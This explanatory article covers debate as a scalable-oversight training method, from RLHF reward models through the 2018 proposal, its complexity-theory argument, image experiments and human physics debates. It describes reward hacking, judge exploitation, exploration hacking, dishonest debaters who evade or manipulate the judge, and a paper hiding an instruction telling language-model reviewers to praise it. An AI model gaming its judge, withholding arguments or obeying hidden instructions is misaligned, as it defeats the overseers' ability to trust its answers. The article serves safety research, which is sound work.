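# Debate as a training method for question-answering models

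## Why answers that people cannot check are hard to train on

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems that answer questions. Two copies of a system argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets each copy's reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 in *AI Safety via Debate*, hoping that a true answer would be easier to defend under attack than a false one. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a line of research on supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully assess. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described the goal as getting language models to correctly and reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. The usual way of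 training such models may not achieve this, because it depends on a rater who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Training on ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This alone does not make it good at answering questions, so developers then train it on ratings of its answers. When people give the ratings, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the work into learning what the user wants and learning how to achieve it.

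A question-answering model writes several answers to one question, and a person ranks or scores them. Developers use many such ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give to an answer to a given question. The language model then answers many more questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The reward model saves labour because, as Leike and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning needs too many trials for a person to practically rate every one. People continue to rate new answers during training so that developers can update the reward model as the language model's answers change.

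Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the person with another model, usually one given written instructions on what to prefer. This is cheaper and much faster, and the other steps stay the same.

Neither procedure contains a term for truth. Suppose that a rater approves 80% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. Correct answers then receive more reward on average, and the model drifts towards them. Random errors by the rater narrow the gap between the two rates and slow learning, but they do not change its direction. Systematic errors do change the direction. If the rater approves 95% of some family of wrong answers, such as fluent, confident ones with a plausible citation, those answers receive the highest reward, and more training moves the model further towards them.

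This is called reward hacking, where a system raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not mean to reward. It can happen without any intent on the system's part. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, which measures translation quality so poorly that a system trained directly to raise it produces degenerate output. Model raters also have weaknesses, and some people already write to exploit them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type and in the colour of the graph, telling any language model that read it to review the paper favourably. Someone hid that instruction on purpose, but reinforcement learning could lead a model to write text with the same effect simply because such text scored well when the model happened to produce it.

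Developers can avoid most of this by grading answers against a key where one exists, or by running tests on code, but questions that have no key remain difficult.

### A case from October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

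Errors surfaced within a day. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others over a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to hold up or be repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries about the larger part of the work, which has no Lean check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reviewed thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of interest and only one with formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

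The release came out of an evaluation and reveals little about how OpenAI trained the model, but it does suggest the difficulty a rater would face. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tells of a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, described one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. These are two anecdotes, and the model may well have been wrong. But if these judgments had been ratings in a training run, both papers would have scored badly, and neither score would have been based on knowing whether the theorem was true.

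The model's own checking may give some reason to worry less. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the withdrawn manuscripts all came from the group without Lean proofs, and argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. This inference is reasonable for the collection as a whole but weaker for any single manuscript, because the number of errors found depends on how many people have managed to read it. Even a Lean proof does not fully settle whether a manuscript is correct. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics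 does not add up*, 2026).

Finding enough people to grade answers is a separate obstacle. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that nobody could hire enough people to grade proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad for reinforcement learning. An OpenAI model reached that level a month later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, which also cites Tao's remark. So a shortage of graders did not hold models back on Olympiad proofs. Graders for research problems are harder to find, though, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

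### Checking an answer and finding one

A rater can judge an answer without being able to produce it. Leike and colleagues build their whole programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If that holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves.

To find out by hand whether 8,633 is prime, one tries dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 92, the whole part of its square root. Anyone told that it equals 89 times 97 can confirm this with one multiplication, but checking the bare answer "not prime" means repeating the search. For this reason, Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception to their assumption that outcomes are easier to evaluate than to produce. They add that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.

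If a second system can point a judge to the one line in a long answer that needs attention, the judge needs to verify only that line and may be able to supervise a system with far more knowledge than their own. Leike and colleagues proposed doing this in stages, with each trained system helping the user evaluate the next. In debate, this help comes from an opponent, which has an incentive to look for the flaw.

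The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* raised two possible limits of debate. For some questions, even the simplest argument for the correct answer may be too complex for any human judge. People may also have blind spots that practice cannot remove, so they would keep misjudging certain topics or types of argument even after repeated correction.

### The terms, on one question

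The judge in the example below can multiply and divide but has patience for only one or two calculations. The question is still whether 8,633 is prime.

In a debate, one **debater** argues that 8,633 is prime and claims to have tried all 24 candidate divisors and found that none divides it. The other argues that it is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. The **judge** multiplies 89 by 97, gets 8,633, and decides in favor of the second debater, who receives a reward while the first receives a penalty. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the size of the reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of an answer, the debater defending it receives a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one.

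An opponent can also help when the honest debater has no short proof. For example, a debater who correctly argues that 8,641 is prime can only show a tedious list of failed divisions. The opponent has to name a factor, and any factor it names will fail when the judge tries it. The judge can treat that failure as evidence that the number is prime, but only if the opponent was strong enough to find any factor that existed.

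Some debates have unequal roles. A **proposer** can give any answer, for instance that 8,633 is prime, and a **critic** assesses or attacks it, in this case by pointing out that 8,633 is divisible by 89. The judge accepts or rejects the proposer's answer.

In **consultancy**, the comparison condition for debate, one system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. A consultant assigned to argue that a number is prime earns its reward only if the judge agrees. The judge may question it, but the consultant has no reason to mention that the number is divisible by 89, and the judge lacks the patience for the 24 divisions needed to find that factor. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent adds anything to what a judge could learn from one persuasive and possibly dishonest adviser.

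**Self-play** is training in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. One copy argues that a number is prime and the other argues that it is not. After the verdict, the algorithm adjusts the model, which then plays both sides of the next debate. Because the opponent improves at the same rate, a trick should, in principle, not keep winning for long.

**Best-of-N** draws N outputs from a model, such as eight arguments for the answer "prime", has the judge or a stand-in score them, and keeps the most convincing one. The model itself does not change. Researchers use this as a substitute for training because it takes less compute and also favours whatever the judge rewards. However, it can only select from what the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can, over many small adjustments, reach behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown.

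In machine learning, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. If two models say a number is prime and a third gives its factors, "prime" still wins unless the factors change another model's answer. These methods have no outside judge, and no model gains from another's defeat. They work best when each model is already trying to be right and the models make different mistakes. Judged debate doesn't assume good faith. When asked why a system should defend a position it might not hold, the speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* compared the situation to a criminal trial, in which everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

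### An aid to judging, or a source of reward

Developers could use judged debate to help somebody decide whether to trust an answer. The judge reads the arguments about 8,633, reaches a verdict and acts on it, but the verdict does not change the debaters. The measure that matters in that case is **judge accuracy**, the share of verdicts that are right.

The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training. The judge's verdict replaces the plain rating used as the reward in RLHF, in the hope that the model will learn to give better answers. Users may later question the model without a debate, so the measure that matters to them is **answer accuracy**, the share of the proposer's own answers that are right, regardless of the judge's verdict.

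The two can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, a proposer answers 100 questions, a critic responds to each answer, and a judge accepts or rejects the answer. A verdict is right if the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Answer accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 48 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 66 | 70% |
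| Run A | 50% | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Run B | 80% | 40 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 45 | 55% |
| Run C | 60% | 57 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 91 | 63% |

In run A, the critic has learned to expose real mistakes, so the judge is right far more often, but the proposer's answers have become worse. In run B, the critic calls nearly every answer wrong and the judge is partly persuaded, so judge accuracy falls by 15 points. The proposer still improves by 20 points, because the judge accepts correct answers half the time and wrong ones only a quarter of the time, which means correct answers are still rewarded more often.

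Run C is a case of judge exploitation, the form that reward hacking takes in debate. The proposer now wins 91 verdicts, up from 66, but it is right exactly as often as before. It also has less incentive to be right, because the judge now accepts 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones, compared with 80% and 45% at the start. A developer who watched only the proposer's reward would think Run C was the best of the three runs.

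Filling in such a table requires knowing which answers are correct. Researchers therefore test debate mostly on questions that have an answer key, which they keep from the judge. They then have to argue separately that the result would carry over to questions without an answer key.

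## The 2018 proposal and its claim that truth is easier to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question, which may come with material attached, such as a CV for the question "Should we interview Eve?"
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
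4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The fifth step makes the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but they worried that debaters who could both win might settle on statements that sound consistent but are false.

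The debaters choose which answers to defend. A debater defends a false answer only if it predicts that doing so will win, and if both debaters identify the same answer as correct, both can give it and compete to support it better.

Training by self-play keeps the opponents equally strong. This matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. The approach was modeled on AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero already fits their scheme if one treats the rules of Go as the judge. A novice who could never choose a champion's moves can still count the score at the end. As in RLHF, a reward model trained on people's verdicts would judge most of the debates. After training, the user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

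### The holiday example

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

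The judge's confidence is a bad guide to when a debate should stop. After Bob's first move, the judge might have felt sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport. After the next move, they might have felt just as sure of Alaska because they didn't know about the faster passport service.

The debaters never mention most of what could be said about the two places, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Each statement answers the one before it, and a debater who abandons its line of argument loses. If Alice had replied to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

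A debater also loses if its opponent refutes just one of its points, however good the others were. This rule differs from competitive debating between people, where a speaker loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered, and Irving and colleagues thought judges might find it unnatural. It also fits poorly with cases built from many weak pieces of evidence, so the researchers suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

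### The central claim

The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues described the proposal as assuming that a debater finds honesty easier than lying.

These claims are slightly different. The first compares the liar's task with the opponent's, and the second compares two options open to the same debater. The first is probably more useful because it also covers attacks on true answers. If Bob raises a false objection to a true answer, he is the liar, and Alice has to refute him.

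Either version bundles together four claims, and each could be false while the others were true.

1. If both debaters play perfectly, the honest one wins. This fails if some false answer has no refutation that the judge would accept.
2. The honest debater can win without far more computation than its opponent. This fails if lies are cheap to construct and expensive to expose, as with obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw.
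3. Training leads the model to this way of playing. Chess has a perfect strategy too, and nobody has found it.
4. Real judges reward it. A person may prefer the fluent liar or simply lose track.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, arrived at much the same division in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) when they asked what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They require a game whose best strategies are honest, even for debaters with realistic computing limits, and human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough.

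They add a danger in training, exploration hacking, that the 2018 paper did not discuss in these terms. A model might avoid trying certain good counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. They admit that nobody currently knows how to guarantee that a model is not doing this.

Leike and colleagues asked in particular for evidence on whether the assumption holds outside subjects where statements are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The 2018 paper offered a mathematical argument for the perfect-play claim and reported a small experiment with images.

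### What an opponent adds, in complexity theory

The mathematics comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. The number of steps may grow like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, but may not double with every added symbol.

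Without help, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. With evidence from a single debater, it can also answer questions in NP, the class where every "yes" has a short certificate that the program can check. One such question, adapted from Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), is whether a party has ten guests, no two of whom know each other. Finding ten such guests may require an enormous search, but once somebody names them, the program only has to check 45 pairs.

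Now suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual strangers has exactly ten members. Ten names prove that a group of ten exists, but they do not rule out a group of eleven, and there seems to be no short proof that does. In a debate, Alice names ten guests and her opponent, Bob, tries to name eleven. If Alice is right, Bob will fail, and the judge will have checked at most 100 pairs.

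Alice can guarantee a win if there is a move for her such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge rules in her favor. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. The problems that debates with a fixed number of turns can solve make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can instead grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

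Arora and Barak present this last step as a standard theorem. Irving and colleagues apply it to debate, where it means that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. They compare direct answering (P) to supervised learning, where a model copies a person's answers, and NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person has to recognise a good answer.

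### One path through a million

A judge can settle a huge tree of arguments by looking at one line of it. Suppose Alice and Bob debate for 20 moves, ten each, with two options at each move. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible debates, and the judge can tell who won any one of them from its final position.

Working backwards from the end shows who should win from any position. Alice has a winning position on her turn if at least one of her two options leads to a win for her, and on Bob's turn only if both of his options do. Repeating this up to the first move gives the rightful winner of the whole tree. If both sides play perfectly, the rightful winner always stays in a winning position, so the one debate that takes place ends in that side's favour. The judge checks only one of the 1,048,576 final positions.

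Without an opponent, Alice would need a prepared answer to every possible sequence of Bob's ten replies, covering 2^10 = 1,024 final positions. In a debate of 40 moves, she would have to cover more than a million. With an opponent, the judge would check only one final position in either case.

Irving and colleagues apply the idea to counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 and must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 in the lower half and 38,635 in the upper half, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice divides it in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat this. After 20 halvings she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. If Alice had given true figures throughout, every half Bob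 pointed to would have had the right figure and he would have lost.

Bob can only do this if he knows the correct count for each half. The judge's work is easy because the debaters do all the hard work. The proof allows them unlimited computing power and assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge, although limited, never makes a mistake.

Even occasional mistakes can make the rightful winner lose. Suppose Bob should win a 20-move debate, but Alice plays perfectly and any mistake by Bob makes him lose. If Bob finds the right move 95% of the time, he wins only about 60% of such debates (0.95^10, since he makes half the moves). With 200 moves, he would win fewer than 1%. Real debates may be more forgiving than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

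The assumption of unlimited computing power is also a problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater in the original scheme may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. The theory therefore left open whether a dishonest debater has the advantage when both have realistic limits. They and others have since designed debate rules that try to address this problem.

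They also cite Shamir's 1992 proof that a single untrusted prover, without an opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the verifier can question it. But proofs of this kind need a task with an exact mathematical definition, and the theorem is false once the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two provers can still work in that case. This is a better argument for having an opponent than the PSPACE result alone, because debate is supposed to use human judgement.

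According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, nobody has proved that P is smaller than NP or PSPACE. This is a minor worry, since few theorists expect the classes to be equal. Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy led them to hope that the judge's limits need not cap what a model can learn.

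### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in early 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it beforehand on randomly chosen non-black pixels and then kept it fixed.

The two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After declaring their digits, they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about what it contained.

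A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each pixel in this experiment by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, which approximates perfect play. To give the liar the best chance of winning, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the lies succeeded.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Debate, lie not declared in advance | Debate, both digits declared |
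|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column shows how much depends on the declaration. Without it, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can switch to a different wrong digit depending on which pixels have already appeared. Declaring the digits accounts for about half of the total gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four.

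OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, suggests that the honest debater succeeded because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, possibly because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. The easiest way to show that a 5 is not an 8 would be to reveal a black spot where an 8 would have ink.

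The result supports the claim about perfect play, for this judge and these images. Because a program searched for the moves, the experiment did not test whether training would find honest play, and it also did not test whether people would reward such play. *AI safety via debate* argues that if honesty beats every lie, a model trained to play perfectly would become honest, but the experiment fixed in advance which player was honest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík used debate that same year to train an image classifier.

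Comparing debate with random pixels also leaves open whether the debate format itself helped, since a single adviser with the same search program might have chosen pixels that helped the judge just as much.

### The rerun of August 2026

In August 2026 researchers reran the experiment with consultancy as a comparison. They used three collections of images, which were digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. Each collection had two versions, the original and one altered so that a simple linear classifier could do no better than guess.

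The rerun did not require anyone to be honest. The proposer, or the consultant when there was no opponent, gave the answer it expected the judge to score highest. The rerun could therefore measure answer accuracy, which the 2018 design could not.

The first part used a frozen judge, trained on random cells as in 2018. The researchers varied how hard the debaters optimised by having them choose at random from their best few options, their best few hundred, or all of them. At the weakest setting, the cells are random, and the consultant names the answer that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 sets of four cells. The table covers three of the six collections, with judge accuracy in the first column and answer accuracy in the others.

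| Images | Judge, one random set of cells | Average over all sets | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Colour photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

As the consultant optimised harder, its answers got worse on all six collections, by 3 to 23 percentage points. It was finding the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge, a very pure form of judge exploitation. Debate's results stayed roughly the same, and with optimisation at full strength, debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points.

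However, debate barely beat the average over all sets, a baseline that requires no skill. Even with both debaters at their best setting, its lead was under one point on four collections and never reached three. Debate still had much room to improve on the altered clothing images, where well-chosen cells could have led the same judge to the right answer 97% of the time.

The second part used judges that had practised on the game. Each version of the game allowed 1,296 selections of cells per image, and the judge learned from the true label after each one. When the judge could also see the proposer's answer, two-turn debates ended within about a point of consultancy. Four-turn debates did worse than consultancy, by about 6 points on the digits and 8 to 10 on the altered clothing images. The researchers had no clear explanation, though part of the reason might be that a fixed number of tries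 covers a smaller share of a four-turn game.

The trained judges mostly learned to believe the proposer's answer. This worked because they also learned to give low scores to answers contradicted by the visible cells, which penalized lying even without an opponent. Hiding which side had revealed which cell made little difference.

Given these results, much of the judge's improvement in the 2018 experiment, from 59.4% to 88.9%, could well have come from having any capable program choose the pixels, rather than from having an opponent. In the rerun, a consultant that tried only to win raised the judge's accuracy on the digits from 60.6% to 90.4%, and adding an opponent raised it another 5 points. The two set-ups differ in many details, so these shares don't carry over exactly.

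The rerun also suggests that debate helped mainly because the opponent kept the proposer from exploiting the judge's weak spots, and that the opponent made little difference once training had removed most of them. Debate lost its lead once the judge understood the game, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Neither result would be expected if debate worked as the PSPACE argument describes.

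The trained judges arguably deserve less weight. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters requires knowing the right answers, and an overseer doesn't know them on hard questions. People can practise judging, but nobody can correct all their blind spots with labelled examples. A human judge may therefore be more like the frozen network, in which case protection against exploitation matters a lot.

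The images are a limitation too. A random patch of a shirt is weak evidence that the picture shows a shirt, but a random line from a book usually has no bearing on a question about the book. Identifying a shirt may also require no long chain of reasoning that a debate could break into steps. The researchers acknowledged that debate might do better in other settings.

### Weaknesses that the 2018 paper named

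Irving and colleagues gave far more space to how debate could fail than to reasons for optimism. Many of their worries concerned the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues took the PSPACE argument to imply some threshold of competence above which the judge no longer limits how well debate works, but it was unknown whether people are above it. If they are not, majority votes, practice or choosing better judges might help.

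They also imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference whose logical form the judge can check without understanding the terms. The researchers expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that merely looked logical.

Some questions may not reduce to a single disputed point. Counts and sums do, because a wrong total must contain a wrong part, but it is less clear that a judgement weighing many considerations does. Processes that involve chance are also difficult. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose the events so that every step looked plausible while the outcome was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural form of debate that prevents this.

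"AI safety via debate" says a debater should be able to win on questions that are too hard by arguing that nobody can settle them. But if that argument wins too often, debate becomes useless. Developers could measure how often debaters use it, but they might not notice when a debater should have used it and didn't.

Training could go wrong even with a good judge. The model might become honest, forget how to expose lies because it no longer encounters any, and then start lying successfully again. Having it play against older versions of itself sometimes prevents such cycles. If the judge only names a winner, a losing debater might also gamble on a misleading argument, just as a Go player who is behind starts risky fights. The judge could reduce this by giving a graded score, though this would make the judge's task harder.

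OpenAI acknowledged that training a model to debate takes more computation than training it to answer directly, so developers might choose a less safe method that needs less computation. Irving and colleagues replied in part that looking for objections to one's own argument is a good way to think, and that strong models might do it anyway.

The 2018 proposal discussed one worry under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" A sufficiently strong debater might manipulate the judge, or break into the software so that both sides win forever. Short statements would make manipulation harder, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt, though only if it noticed in time. The proposal added that ordinary reinforcement learning carries the same risk of reward hacking.

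They thought researchers could study much of this without waiting for better models, by having people play the debaters. They built a website for a first version, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. Each may reveal one true pixel to a judge who cannot see the picture. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden in effect concedes the point. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won, even though the players generally limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the dishonest player time to invent a detailed lie.

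## Human debates in 2019 and 2020 and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The cat-and-dog game was an early attempt to study debate with people in every role. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) made the general case for such experiments, which need no machine learning and can test whether human judges reward honesty. They announced in a blog post of the same name that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

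The experiments were meant to answer, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because experts have little practice at lying about their own field, so an honest debater's victory over a clumsy liar would be weak evidence about a model that training had made good at lying.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument, and who drops a bias once somebody points it out, should reach answers they could not have found alone. But a debater trained to win will supply arguments that suit the judge's biases, and a judge who welcomes any such argument should end up further from the truth. The 2018 paper had also raised the idea that judges must meet a threshold of competence. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and the threshold might vary so much between questions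 that even strong judges would often fall short. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

Suitable questions are hard to find. Each needs a known answer that can be kept from the judge, a plausible wrong answer, some facts the judge can check, and a full argument too long for one debater to write out.

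Irving and Askell describe two informal debates at OpenAI about theoretical computer science. One was about whether random choices let a fast program solve problems it otherwise could not. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding to correct it. In the other debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar described a fast algorithm, and the debaters narrowed their dispute to whether one of its steps kept the probabilities adding up to one. This time the judge, and several others who read the transcript, picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not treat either debate as real data, but they concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

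### A model in which nobody lies

Debate can fail even when neither debater says anything false. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey showed this with a mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They call a debate truth-promoting if it always leads to a true answer when both sides play their best, and they measure a debate's error by how far its answer is from the truth.

In the simplest version, feature debate, the world is a list of facts and the answer depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, which can stand for a probability. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time for a fixed number of rounds. The model leaves out lies because the judge could check a disputed fact and penalise the liar. The judge knows the correct starting odds, updates on each revealed fact, and gives the higher reward to the debater whose answer is closer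 to the judge's final estimate.

Suppose the question is whether all three bolts in a bridge are sound, and each bolt has an even chance of being sound. If all three are sound and the debate has three rounds, the honest debater can reveal every bolt and the judge becomes certain. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that N rounds are enough whenever the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without help.

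If the bridge has ten sound bolts and the debate still lasts three rounds, the honest debater reveals three of them while the opponent discusses only the paint. The judge gives each of the other seven bolts an even chance of being sound, so the chance that all are sound is (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Debaters do best by matching the judge's final estimate, so both would answer that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe. If one bolt were cracked, the honest debater could prove it in one move.

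The judge in this model treats the facts as if nobody had selected them, and so ignores that an opponent who knew of a cracked bolt would have revealed it. A real judge could notice the omission, but it would be good evidence that no bolt was cracked only if the opponent could have found a cracked one. OpenAI's experiments later ran into trouble because this condition did not always hold.

Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a debater reveals an unlikely problem and the honest side must use one or more turns to reveal the equally unlikely fix. They suggest checking whether rewards change when the debaters speak in a different order, since a large change means the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This check would miss the failure with the ten bolts, because the order makes no difference there.

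Debaters in the model can only reveal single facts. Kovařík and Carey thought broad claims, which commit a debater to a position the opponent can later attack, were probably critical to making debate work. The debaters in OpenAI's experiments could make such claims.

### Physics questions and lay judges

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Christiano and Irving ran debates about physics. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the underlying problem to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. The team wanted rules under which a layperson could reliably reward a physicist for being right.

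The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require conceptual understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team looked for questions that the debaters reliably got right, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single insight could settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody could explain why.

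The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. In each debate, one was honest and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The first judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who tended to rush. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on a debate.

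Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read and decide. They debated mostly among themselves and changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy worked. This exposed weaknesses quickly, but it produced a list of failures and repairs rather than a success rate for a single set of rules.

The work continued through 2020 with outside judges from another platform, many of whom were inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a screening test that selected careful people who knew little physics. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

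### How dishonest debaters won, and the rules that followed

In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters often won by evasion. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and changed the subject with a different question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

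The team replaced free text with structured rounds. Each debater writes an argument of two to four short claims and then objects to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The last round is about a single narrow claim and decides the whole debate. Both debaters write at the same time because dishonest debaters had also gained an advantage by framing the problem misleadingly and leaving the honest side to attack that framing.

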